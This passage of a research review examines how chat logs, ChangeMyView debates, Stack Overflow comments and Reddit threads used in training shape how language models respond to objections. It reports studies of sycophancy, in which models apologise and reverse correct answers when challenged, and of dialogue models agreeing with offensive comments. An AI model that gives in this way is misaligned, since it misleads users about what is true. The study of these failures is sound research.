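| Approves or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Only the 31 objections are clearly pushback, so it occurred in at most 14% of these conversations. Its share of user messages depends on how long the conversations were. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, went back to 74 of the 77 conversations with feedback and labelled every follow-up message (each user message after the first), 148 in all. The remaining 149 conversations each had at least one follow-up message, so the 31 objections were among at least 297 follow-up messages, or no more than about one in ten.

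The boundaries between the categories are debatable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give "Are you sure?" as an example of asking for clarification, but sycophancy tests commonly use that question as a challenge. If all 24 clarification requests counted as pushback, the share could reach 19%.

Larger counts exist, but they are less reliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to extract 173,859 examples of feedback from the full dataset. When they tested this method on the conversations they had labelled by hand, only 43% of the examples it found were correct, and it identified no bare objections.

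Liu and colleagues found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-up messages from WildChat (92%), counting all five categories in the table, but the sample was only 34 conversations. The share for LMSYS was 72%, which is inflated because the conversations were chosen for containing feedback.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used a different classification on WildChat and on logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It reports that 18% of user turns were repairs, which correct a misunderstanding, and 5% were reformulations of an earlier request. When a human played the assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%. But the paper also says that 10.7% of WildChat sessions restart an earlier one and that this exceeds the rate of repair, which is inconsistent with the 18% figure. Perhaps the 18% and the 5% were swapped.

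A rate of 5–20% of follow-up messages is consistent with most of this evidence, but many of the messages counted don't dispute facts. "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python" and "No, I wanted..." are repairs that clarify what the user wanted. Only the user knows that, so the right response is to comply. None of these counts separates such repairs from messages like Ben's, where the assistant might be right.

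### What the models reply

In Ana's thread, either person could have turned out to be right, and each concedes something. A chat log is less balanced, because one party is there to serve the other. Fine-tuning also normally trains a model only on the assistant's messages, with the user's messages as context. A new model trained on chat logs therefore learns how an older model reacted to objections, including any habit of apologising and giving in.

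Examples of this are easy to find. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes replies such as "You are correct, I apologize for the mistake earlier." The paper quotes them to illustrate a category called apologies, so they don't show how typical such replies are. Some of the concessions may have been right. In one, ChatGPT agrees with a student that the mean of some test scores is about 12.167, not 11.

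Nobody appears to have tallied how the models in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M responded to objections. The closest evidence comes from simulated objections. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 210 questions about health, law, history and other subjects, then challenged each answer with scripted objections such as "That's completely false." Another language model classified the 32,340 replies.

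The models validated the user, for example by apologising or praising the objection, in 85% of replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. They softened the claim in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. Only a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim intact. At least for these models, then, an objection did not usually lead to both an apology and a retreat.

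Models in the public chat logs may drop a claim when challenged more often than newer models do, since the logs mostly contain models from 2023 and 2024. Alnasser and colleagues tested several models from 2025 and 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The share of replies that dropped the claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for an older DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. They also cite a 2024 test by Laban and colleagues, in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?"

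A reply that just repeats the answer counts as keeping the claim, even though it doesn't defend it. When questions asked for advice, 28% of replies referred the matter to an outside authority. For health advice the figure was 57%, often with a suggestion to see a doctor. Such referrals may be sensible, but they don't show a model how to weigh an objection.

When Ana writes that she had it backwards, readers can infer that her view has changed. But if assistants apologize or say "you're right" whether or not they change their answer, a model trained on their replies may also learn to treat these phrases as courtesies and associate conceding less with being persuaded.

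An objection doesn't reliably lead to a better answer either. Liu and colleagues used a reward model (a model trained to score responses) to compare the answers before and after negative feedback, taking the feedback into account. The later answer won 58% of the time in LMSYS, where a 13-billion-parameter model called Vicuna produced about half of the conversations, and 74% of the time in WildChat. So a model that imitates these revisions will often imitate a change for the worse. Apologies don't always placate the user, either. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found higher odds of a hostile message right after an apology in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The apology may not cause the hostility, since conversations with apologies have often gone wrong already.

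Training on users' reactions has had mixed results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on responses that users had approved of, and GPT-4 preferred it to the base model in 78% of comparisons. But a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen chats was preferred in 75%. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about. Training on rewrites that took the complaint into account led to lower scores on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult real requests, than training on rewrites that ignored it. Liu and colleagues also noticed that users tended to praise a model when it went along with an inappropriate request. Rewarding praised answers could therefore encourage compliance, although neither group measured sycophancy.

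### Clarifying questions and preference optimization

When someone objects without giving a reason, a model can ask what seems wrong instead of standing firm or giving in. If Ana had asked Ben this, he might have explained himself straight away. Linguists call moves like this grounding acts because they establish common ground between speakers.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied three grounding acts, which speakers use to establish shared understanding: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took human conversations from emotional support, language teaching and charity fundraising, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each message by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, given the conversation so far. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding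 act. In emotional support, 28% of the human messages included a follow-up question, compared with 11% of the model's. Humans asked for clarification in 3% of messages, and the model never did.

In their 2025 analysis of real chats from WildChat and Bing Chat, Shaikh and colleagues found a similar gap. Assistants asked for clarification in 2% of turns and users in 6%. Assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for human assistants.

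The 2023 experiments tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the emotional support conversations at ten points in each stage of fine-tuning, to find where the gap comes from. SFT made no clear difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of training on preference pairs, made the model worse at using each of the three acts where a human would have. The correlations between the amount of DPO and agreement with humans ranged from −0.70 to −0.89.

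The effect on the number of grounding acts was less consistent. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages after SFT to 16% after DPO, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%, and clarifying questions stayed below 1%. The timing of all three got worse. When prompted to ask more questions, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of messages, far more than the human supporters did, but its agreement with them about when to ask improved only slightly.

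Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama models trained on a mixture of OpenAssistant, SHP and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies. After DPO, the rate of grounding acts was 12% lower on average, and agreement with humans was 42.5% lower. The human-written text in the preference data evidently didn't prevent the decline, but because the datasets were mixed, we can't tell what each one contributed.

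A likely reason is that preference data usually rewards the best single reply. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic preference set used for the Mistral model, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, against 18.4% of the rejected ones. A clarifying question helps only in the next turn, after the user has answered it, and a judge comparing two replies to the same prompt doesn't see that turn.

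## What the replies contain: ChangeMyView debates and comments on Stack Overflow answers

Unlike a preference pair, a forum thread includes the other person's response, unless a pipeline removes it. How much a model loses when that happens depends on what people write in nested replies. Researchers have studied these replies closely on ChangeMyView, where people argue about opinions, and on Stack Overflow, where programmers correct one another's answers.

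### Where a changed mind appears in a thread

ChangeMyView is a Reddit community that started in January 2013 and had over 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). Posters must hold the opinion they post, explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters, be open to changing their mind and be available to start replying within three hours. Anyone who replies directly to the post must challenge some part of it or ask a clarifying question.

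When an argument changes the poster's mind, the poster replies to it with a delta (the character Δ, a mathematical symbol for change) and explains how and why the view changed. A program called DeltaBot then confirms the award. Under the rules, posters should award a delta whenever their view has changed "in some way", so a delta can mark anything from a full reversal to a small qualification.

Under these rules, the first challenge to a post is a root reply, and the poster gives a delta in reply to a challenge, so the poster's delta is at depth two or deeper. A corpus of only posts and root replies therefore contains all the first challenges but none of the posters' deltas. The ChangeMyView pairs in Stanford Human Preferences have this gap.

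*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) identifies 2,262 posts in which a root reply won a delta with no further discussion. Each exchange consists of a claim, an objection and an admission, and a pipeline that stops at root replies loses a single message, the admission.

### When posters give in and when they hold out

Most research on ChangeMyView uses a collection of threads from January 2013 to August 2015 that Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) gathered for *Winning Arguments*. They analysed 18,363 threads, with 1.1 million messages from almost 70,000 people, and set aside another 2,263 for testing. *ARGUS* (2026) counts 11,643 deltas in the collection, roughly one per hundred messages.

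One of the threads is about tontines, pools of money whose yearly payouts go to the members still alive. The poster thinks they should be legal. One challenger argues with the poster for eleven messages, and both stay polite, but neither gives way. Another challenger arrives later and wins a delta with a single reply. Training on the whole thread would expose a model to both the arguments the poster resisted and the one the poster yielded to.

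ChangeMyView posters hold out much more often than they concede. Tan and colleagues looked at threads with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster. In about 70% of them, the poster gave no delta, despite having asked others to change their mind. A model that learned from such threads how often people give in would not learn to give in at the first objection.

When a post attracted at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The pattern also held among people who were new to the site, so experienced debaters replying first doesn't seem to fully explain it. Perhaps the early challengers use up the best arguments.

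Posters were more likely to change their minds when more people argued against them, though each extra challenger added less. This could be because posters give in when outnumbered, or because a larger group comes up with more arguments. To separate the two explanations, Tan and colleagues compared branches of a thread, since people within one branch usually discuss the same argument. Among branches with the same number of replies, those with a single challenger changed the poster's mind more often than those with several. That counts against the idea that numbers alone persuade people, although another explanation might be that weak arguments attract more participants.

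Tan and colleagues looked at exchanges between the poster and a single challenger, and counted the challenger's replies. As the number of replies increased, the chance of a delta rose at first and then fell. About one in 3,000 challengers who made five replies succeeded, and none of the 129 who made six or more did.

Part of this decline is due to selection, because easily persuaded posters give their deltas early and mostly stubborn ones remain in the later rounds. The number of exchanges also drops suspiciously steeply, from thousands at five replies to 129 at six or more. Reddit hides very deep replies behind a link, so the collection may be missing the ends of some long exchanges, and possibly a few late deltas.

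Still, a model that learned from these threads would predict that the poster concedes after one of the first few objections or not at all. When writing as the challenger, it would be more likely to stop after about four attempts. When writing as the poster, it would become less likely to give in as the same person kept pressing, unlike a chatbot that gives in to repetition. But if the sixth objection contains the decisive fact, the poster should concede, and a model that had learned only to count rounds would not.

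Tan and colleagues then asked whether the wording of an argument predicts its success. They paired each winning argument with a losing one from the same thread, choosing the loser whose opening reply was most similar in vocabulary. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in two replies, leaving out very common words, the similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is zero when the replies share no words and one when they use the same set. This produced 3,456 pairs for training a classifier and 807 for testing it. Guessing would pick the winner 50% of the time. A classifier that used the replies' vocabulary got 59.6% right, and one that used only the overlap in wording between each reply and the original post got 65.1%.

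Winning replies shared a smaller fraction of their content words with the post, presumably because they brought in something new. They were also longer, included more links, used calmer language and had more hedges such as "it could be the case". When Tan and colleagues cut the two replies in each pair to the same length, the winning replies still had more links and less overlap with the post.

The overlap result shows what a model loses when a pipeline separates replies from the posts they answer. Judging whether a reply adds anything new requires seeing both. Dolma stored them as separate documents, so a model couldn't learn to make this comparison from them.

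It is hard to tell from the post alone whether its author will change position. Human annotators who compared two posts did no better than chance at picking the more persuadable author, and the best classifier scored only 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To learn when people change position, a model will have to rely mostly on the exchange that follows the post.

There is some evidence that language models haven't learned this well. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model judged 1,600 exchanges, half of which had earned a delta. When told that the text came from ChangeMyView, the model was right about 43–46% of the exchanges with a delta and 62–64% of those without one. Its overall accuracy was little better than guessing.

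### Whether conceding a point helps to persuade

Ben agrees with Ana about the boiling point before he explains why her pasta takes longer. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) tested whether moves like this make a delta more likely, using 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments from Tan's collection. A language model described the strategies in each reply, using more than 1,700 different phrases. The researchers and the model reduced these to ten categories, and the model then relabelled the replies using only those ten.

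Separately, two Llama 3 models read each discussion up to a random point and estimated the chance that a delta would follow. Freeborn and colleagues combined these forecasts with the strategy labels in a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The table shows six of the ten coefficients. A positive coefficient means a delta was more likely when a reply used that strategy.

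| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 |

In a simple logistic regression, a coefficient of +0.86 would multiply the odds of a delta by $e^{0.86}$, or about 2.4. Here the effect of each strategy can also vary with the forecast, so this is only a rough guide.

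The study is observational, so it can't show that conceding causes anyone to change their mind, because a poster who is already wavering may draw friendlier replies. A language model also assigned most of the labels, with little human checking, and Freeborn and colleagues warn that the category for logic and evidence may include replies that mention evidence without using it well.

The forecasts themselves were poor. Freeborn and colleagues scored them with the Brier score $B$, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none), and compared it with the score of a reference forecast:

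$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\text{reference}}}.$$

A skill of zero means that a forecast is no better than the reference. Even after rescaling, the models scored −0.030 (70 billion parameters) and −0.022 (8 billion), so they didn't beat the reference despite reading half the discussion. The models may have seen too few complete threads in training, or the text may not contain enough information to predict the outcome. Comparing models trained with and without threads would help show which explanation is right.

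An earlier study, *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018), casts doubt on the benefit of conceding. The researchers counted cases in which a challenger accepts the other person's point and then makes a contrasting one, as Ben does. They used Tan's matched pairs and examined sentences with "but", "though", "however" or "while", words that can introduce a concession but often don't. An expert labelled about 1,000 examples, and crowd workers labelled two more samples of 1,220 each.

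| Sample | Concessions in winning comments | Concessions in losing comments |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 99 | 130 |
| Crowd workers, first sample | 78 | 101 |
| Crowd workers, second sample | 85 | 83 |

Only the first crowd sample showed a statistically significant difference, with concessions less common in winning comments. But the losing comments also contained more "buts", 5,908 compared with 4,403 in the winning ones. Winning comments had 43% of the "buts" and 45% of the concessions in the three samples combined, so conceding seems to have made almost no difference to whether a comment won.

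Musi and colleagues suggest that on a forum whose rules require good faith, readers take a phrase like "I see your point, but" as routine politeness. People outside a discussion may react differently. When Musi and colleagues ran an automatic detector on Yahoo News comments, it found concessions in 49% of those that annotators had labelled persuasive and 33% of the rest. The detector was unreliable, but if the difference is real, it matters for preference data, because the annotators who compare chatbot replies are also outsiders and might reward conciliatory phrases that wouldn't persuade anyone taking part in the argument.

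Freeborn's category is broader than Musi's because it includes offering compromises and finding common ground, which may explain some of the disagreement between their results. Musi's comparison is better controlled, because people labelled the examples and each winning comment was matched with a losing one from the same thread. The two studies are not independent, since both rely on Tan's collection.

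*I understand your perspective* (2026) describes another study that uses the same threads, partly because language models can't have written posts from before 2016.

For training data, how often people concede may matter more than whether conceding works. In the two crowd samples, about one in seven of the contrast words introduced a concession. These concessions come from challengers, and some are in root replies, which a depth-one cut-off keeps. So a corpus without nested replies can still contain plenty of concessions like "you're right about that, but", though it lacks the poster's response, whether a defence or a delta.

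### Corrections under Stack Overflow answers

On Stack Overflow, the question is the original post, answers are root replies and comments on answers are nested replies. *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) counted 22.7 million answers and 32.3 million comments on them as of August 2017. The median comment has 115 characters, so a length filter like Dolma's would remove most comments.

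Zhang and colleagues labelled a random sample of 3,000 comments. Some have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the comment does | Share |
|---|---|
| Adds a clarification, alternative, example or reference | 37.7% |
| Asks a question or requests information | 19.7% |
| Praises the answer | 17.4% |
| Points out a weakness | 17.3% |
| Discusses something irrelevant | 14.7% |
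| Corrects or extends the answer | 5.9% |
| Describes an advantage of the answer | 4.5% |

The weaknesses include flaws or limitations (7.9% of all comments), coding errors (4.6%), disagreements (3.7%) and obsolete advice (1.0%). If the sample is representative, more than five million Stack Overflow comments point out a weakness in an answer. Pushback makes up a broadly similar share of follow-up messages in chat logs, but many of the messages that push back only clarify what the user wanted, while arguments on Stack Overflow are usually about whether something works.

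On Stack Overflow, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. Among comments on accepted answers, 77.1% arrived after the acceptance. One answer, accepted in July 2010, had a score of 376, while a March 2013 comment pointing out a flaw in it had a score of 1,135. A dataset of only questions and accepted answers would include the flawed answer without that comment.

Authors seldom work comments into their answers. Of the answers with comments, 61.9% had never changed, and at most 14.1% changed after a comment. The share that changed because of a comment is lower, since some of those edits had other causes. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) cites an earlier estimate of 4.6%. Many comments don't call for an edit, but *Analyzing comment induced updates on Stack Overflow* (2019) reports that a large number of answers stayed the same even when the comments warranted a change.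 For these answers, a corpus without comments includes the mistake but not the correction.

Obsolete advice is a good test because researchers can check it against software documentation. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for comments with words such as "deprecated" and "outdated", then examined 669 answers that really were obsolete. Users updated 20.5% of them and posted a new answer in 6.3% of cases, after an average of 118 days. Most of the comments (78.6%) gave evidence, such as a version number or a link, and in 44.8% of cases they included a solution. One commenter took three minutes to point out that an answer recommended an obsolete component, and named a replacement, the software version and a reference.

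About a quarter (24.3%) of the comments about obsolescence came from the person who wrote the answer. Some of these people were probably reacting to someone else, but others may have noticed the problem themselves. Their comments would then be a rare source of human self-correction, and these are also nested replies.

When authors accept a correction, they can edit the answer, which often removes the evidence of the correction. *SOTorrent* (2018), which describes a dataset of Stack Overflow's edit histories, reports that authors make 87.4% of edits to their own posts. If a comment points out a bug and the author fixes it, a corpus that stores only the latest version will train a model on a correct answer followed by a complaint that looks baseless. Keeping the comments, as the Common Pile does, can't solve this without the edit history.

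Tang and Nadi (2020), in *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to Recommend Code Maintenance Changes*, looked for edits to Stack Overflow answers that were prompted by comments. Their program paired a comment with a later edit by a different user if the edit added or removed code that the comment mentioned. It found 248,399 pairs across five popular topics. Tang and Nadi checked 1,910 by hand and confirmed 1,482, of which 34% concerned errors, 16% were requests and 13% were corrections. In one pair, a commenter explains that a newer way of specifying a text encoding avoids the need to handle a particular error, and another user then edits the answer to use it.

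### Persuasion and truth

A delta shows that someone was persuaded, but people can be persuaded of false things. This is a serious objection to using deltas as examples of good reasoning, because the ChangeMyView replies that earned them tended to be early, long and calm in tone, and none of these traits makes an argument correct. The findings on evidence conflict. Links were associated with success in Tan's pairs, but Freeborn's coefficient for reasoning and evidence was slightly negative.

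Deltas are an imperfect record even of persuasion. In *Changing Views*, Dutta, Das and Chakraborty (2019) point out that some people hold on to a belief after running out of arguments, while others change their minds without saying so. Many of the disputes also have no checkable answer, such as the example thread in *ARGUS* about whether "be yourself" is useless advice.

A model that learned to concede in the same cases as ChangeMyView posters might therefore accept a false claim if it is polite and well written. It could be better than today's chatbots at holding a correct position when a user just says "that's wrong", but worse when a user argues skilfully for a mistaken belief.

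But a person can reason well and still reach the wrong answer, so a thread can show good reasoning even when nobody knows who is right, if the poster responds to the quality of the reasons. The explanation that comes with a delta helps because it links the change of mind to a particular argument. ChangeMyView may have a bigger weakness for teaching models not to capitulate. Its moderators discourage low-effort replies, so it probably contains few bare objections like Ben's first message, and a model would see few examples of people rightly ignoring one.

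Stack Overflow offers better evidence of whether replies are correct, because programmers can run the code or read the documentation. When Zhang and colleagues checked their first sample of supposedly obsolete answers, a quarter were not obsolete. These answers had been misclassified mainly because the keyword referred to something else or the commenter was only asking or speculating, rather than because commenters had made confident false claims. Tang and Nadi submitted 15 changes based on their pairs to public software projects, and maintainers had accepted 10 by publication.

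The edit histories could also restore the missing change of mind. A developer could put the old version of an answer first, then the comment, then the revised version, so that each document would show an error, a reason to doubt it and a correction. Tang and Nadi's method would supply roughly 250,000 such documents from five topics, although between a fifth and a quarter of the matches between comments and edits would be wrong.

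## Dialogue models trained on whole Reddit threads

If missing threads make models worse at disagreeing, models trained on threads should be better at it. Several dialogue models from before ChatGPT learned from Reddit conversations with the replies in order, and in 2021 researchers measured whom those models agreed with. The results fit poorly with this simple hypothesis.

### How DialoGPT used reply chains

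In *DialoGPT* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues at Microsoft describe a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit discussions from 2005 to 2017. They treated each path from an original post down to an unanswered reply as one conversation. Ana's pasta thread has two such paths: the five-message argument with Ben, and her post followed by Carla's remark about hiking. The replies stayed in order, so Ana's admission would still follow Ben's explanation.

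But the filters would have removed that conversation. The developers dropped conversations longer than 200 words, and with the message lengths assumed earlier, the argument is well over that limit, while Carla's path is just under it. They also dropped conversations containing a web link, which will have removed many arguments that cited evidence. Other rules removed replies that contained square brackets or phrases from a blocklist of offensive language, and replies made up almost entirely of very common three-word sequences. The developers also excluded whole communities that seemed likely to contain offensive content.

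The remaining training data contained 147 million conversations and 1.8 billion words, or about 12 words per conversation if the word count covers whole conversations. DialoGPT therefore learned mostly from short exchanges, so it is a better test of the effect of keeping replies in order than of keeping long debates.

Human judges found the 345-million-parameter version's replies about as relevant as real Reddit replies. The judges didn't score disagreement, but the developers warned that the model might agree with unethical or offensive statements, or disagree with ethical ones.

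### What ToxiChat measured

Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) built a dataset called ToxiChat to test for this in *Just Say No*. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019 and had DialoGPT and GPT-3 each add a reply. They drew half the threads at random, in equal parts from all of Reddit and from communities known for offensive content. The other half came from the same two sources, but a classifier had rated their last comment as offensive. Five crowd workers marked every message in each thread as offensive or safe, and recorded whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards each earlier message. A label of "offensive" or "agrees" counted if at least two workers chose it.

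Among human replies to offensive comments, 42% agreed with the comment, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. DialoGPT and GPT-3 had picked up a weaker form of this pattern, and both were almost twice as likely to agree with offensive comments as with safe ones.

The 42% may be too high, because choosing threads that end in an offensive comment probably brings in extra cases where one person says something offensive and the next joins in. Baheti and colleagues also ran their own classifiers over 5 million threads and again found people about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments as with other comments, so the direction of the effect seems fairly secure. Its size is less certain, because the classifiers were poor at recognising stance, and even the confident predictions used for this count left 27% of replies to offensive comments unclassified.

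Most replies took no side, and labels of agreement were about four times as common as labels of disagreement. Disagreement is less scarce on ChangeMyView, where the rules require a challenge, so keeping threads could add much more disagreement to the training data from some forums than from others.

ToxiChat also says nothing direct about capitulation. The models wrote a single reply to other people's conversation, and nobody objected to it.

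### Safer replies that agree more

Baheti and colleagues then tried two ways of changing DialoGPT's behaviour. In the first, they trained it further on threads whose last reply was both safe and neutral. In the second, they put a label such as "safe" in front of each reply during training, then supplied the label they wanted when the model wrote. Two annotators judged the models' replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. The comparison included Blender, Facebook's chatbot, which was trained first to generate each Reddit comment from the thread above it and then on about 5,000 polite conversations.

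| Model | Agrees | Disagrees | Neutral | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2% | 7.2% | 71.6% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT, further trained on safe and neutral replies | 17.2% | 8.4% | 74.4% | 18.4% |
| DialoGPT with control labels | 21.6% | 9.2% | 69.2% | 22.8% |
| Blender | 26.0% | 14.4% | 59.6% | 13.6% |

In the paper's main result, the best method reduced agreement with offensive comments by 19% (from 21.2% to 17.2%) and offensive replies by 29% (from 26.0% to 18.4%). Neutral replies replaced most of the lost agreement. The model had little chance to learn to object, because Baheti and colleagues had discarded the disagreeing replies after finding only about 10,000 that their classifier labeled with confidence.

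Another version was trained on safe replies, whatever their stance. By the automatic measures, its offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but its agreement with offensive comments rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. Blender likewise gave the fewest offensive replies and agreed with offensive comments the most, often opening with phrases like "I know right?" It also disagreed the most, because it stayed neutral less often. Blender is a much larger model, so its polite fine-tuning can't fully explain these results. Still, filtering for inoffensive replies can evidently make a model more likely to agree with offensive comments.

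### Who chooses to reply

Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment usually don't answer it. If a fraction $a$ of readers agree with a comment, and readers who agree and disagree reply at rates $r_A$ and $r_D$, the share of agreement among the replies that take a side is

$$\frac{a\,r_A}{a\,r_A + (1-a)\,r_D}.$$

Suppose 20 out of 100 readers agree with a comment and 80 don't. If 10% of those who agree reply, but only 1% of those who don't, we should expect 2 replies that agree and 0.8 that disagree. About 71% of the replies would then agree with the comment, though only 20% of readers do.

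Reddit users can ignore a comment, whereas a chatbot has to answer every message. A model trained on threads learns what people say when they choose to reply, then applies it in conversations where most people would have said nothing. Keeping more replies from the same threads doesn't help, because people who read without replying leave no text to train on.

This explanation for ToxiChat's result is a guess that Baheti and colleagues didn't test. Other research does show that people drop out of hostile discussions. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied people whose first comment in one of 104 hateful Reddit communities contained hate speech. Those who received counterspeech (a reply opposing the hate speech) were less likely to keep posting there than similar newcomers who received none. Some of them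 may have changed their minds, but if they left without saying so, the thread contains no concession for a model to learn from.

Politics doesn't fit the same pattern. *Navigating Multidimensional Ideologies with Reddit's Political Compass* (2024) reports that people on the economic left and right interacted more than expected, and that their exchanges were more toxic than expected. Disagreement can therefore attract replies as well as suppress them. A model trained on many forums will absorb several selection effects, and there is no reason to think they cancel out.

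### What toxicity filters remove

ToxiChat's results give curators good grounds for leaving such threads out. *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (2024) also found that 27.9% of replies to toxic Reddit comments were toxic, compared with 19.3% of replies to other comments. Training on toxic text also makes a model more likely to produce it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) further trained GPT-2 on either toxic or non-toxic web text, then had it continue each of a set of harmless prompts 25 times. The chance of at least one toxic continuation was 77% after training on the toxic text and 23% after training on the non-toxic text.

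DialoGPT's phrase blocklist apparently removed the swearing from its training data but left much of the offensive attitude. In ToxiChat, only 3% of the model's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66% of the offensive human comments.

The drawback of training on whole threads is that disagreement is often heated. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) found that replies between supporters of different parties were more toxic than replies between supporters of the same party, in both political and non-political communities. In the hateful communities that Hickey and colleagues studied, counterspeech was less toxic than hate speech but scored 88% higher for toxicity than posts without hate speech. A filter that removes everything above a certain toxicity score would therefore be more likely to remove an objection than small talk.

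Some of those scores are wrong because people often repeat a claim to rebut it, as in "the charge that this group is greedy comes from medieval stereotypes". In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on counterspeech written by experts. Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, flagged 20% of it as hateful, ToxiGen HateBERT flagged 24%, and GPT-4 flagged 9%. The samples were small, so these rates are rough. This error matters for pipelines that store comments separately, because replies that quote their target are among the few that still make sense alone.

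Using a newer language model as the filter could remove even more nested replies. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared model and human labels on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that people had judged non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Deeper replies address someone more often. A second-person word appeared in 23% of non-toxic root comments and 61% of those six or more levels down. Haiku's labels therefore made toxicity appear to rise with depth, while the human labels showed it falling slightly. A filter based on such labels could remove a harmless reply like "you're right about the boiling point, but your pasta will take longer."

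None of this measures how many good rebuttals a real pretraining filter deletes. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with an audit of four filters, including Dolma's toxicity classifier. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text they reviewed. But that figure can't be applied to forum arguments, because the audit used web sentences mentioning gender or regional origin, and its sample was weighted towards cases where automated systems disagreed. Dolma's mild cut-off removed only around 6% of web text, so the absolute loss of good rebuttals may be modest.

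### Toxic data that makes toxicity easier to control

Even toxic text may be worth keeping. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained a series of 1-billion-parameter models on the same clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried to make each model less toxic, for example by finding directions in its activations that correspond to toxicity and pushing the activations away from them as the model generated text.

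Without intervention, a 10% share of 4chan data raised toxicity on one test from 41 to 50 out of 100. With weak steering, however, the 10% model scored 16 and the clean model 36. Strong steering lowered the clean model's score only to 20 and did more damage to its general language prediction. Preference optimization also worked better on the 10% model (27 against 39), while SFT made little difference. The benefit began to shrink when the share of 4chan data exceeded roughly 10–15%.

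Li and colleagues think that when a model is trained on few toxic examples, its representation of toxicity overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. They think more examples make toxicity easier to isolate. Consistent with this, classifiers trained on the models' activations detected toxic text more accurately when the model had been trained on 4chan data.

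By analogy, a model trained on many bad-tempered arguments and spineless concessions might be easier to train out of both, though Li and colleagues measured toxicity and did not test stance. Their result still means that ToxiChat can't settle whether threads are harmful, because a base model's bad habits are a poor guide to its behavior after post-training.

### Models trained to imitate users

Developers now also train models on human messages to simulate users for testing assistants. Some of these models learn from social media, but often only from direct replies to posts. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on pairs of a post on X and a user's reply to it. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) likewise uses direct replies in its English data, so neither model is trained on nested arguments.

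*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserLM-8b, a model fine-tuned on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. In one test, the simulated user asked a question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and suggested talking about something else. UserLM-8b stuck to its question 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o playing a user and 78% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, an assistant model of the same size and family as UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues suggest that the assistant models were so easily diverted because of sycophancy.

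Insisting on an answer isn't the same as defending a claim, though, and nobody seems to have counted how often UserLM-8b objects. Huang (2026) did count objections from newer assistants in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, by selecting WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed and having current models write the user's next message.

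| Who writes the user's reply | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users (main sample) | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
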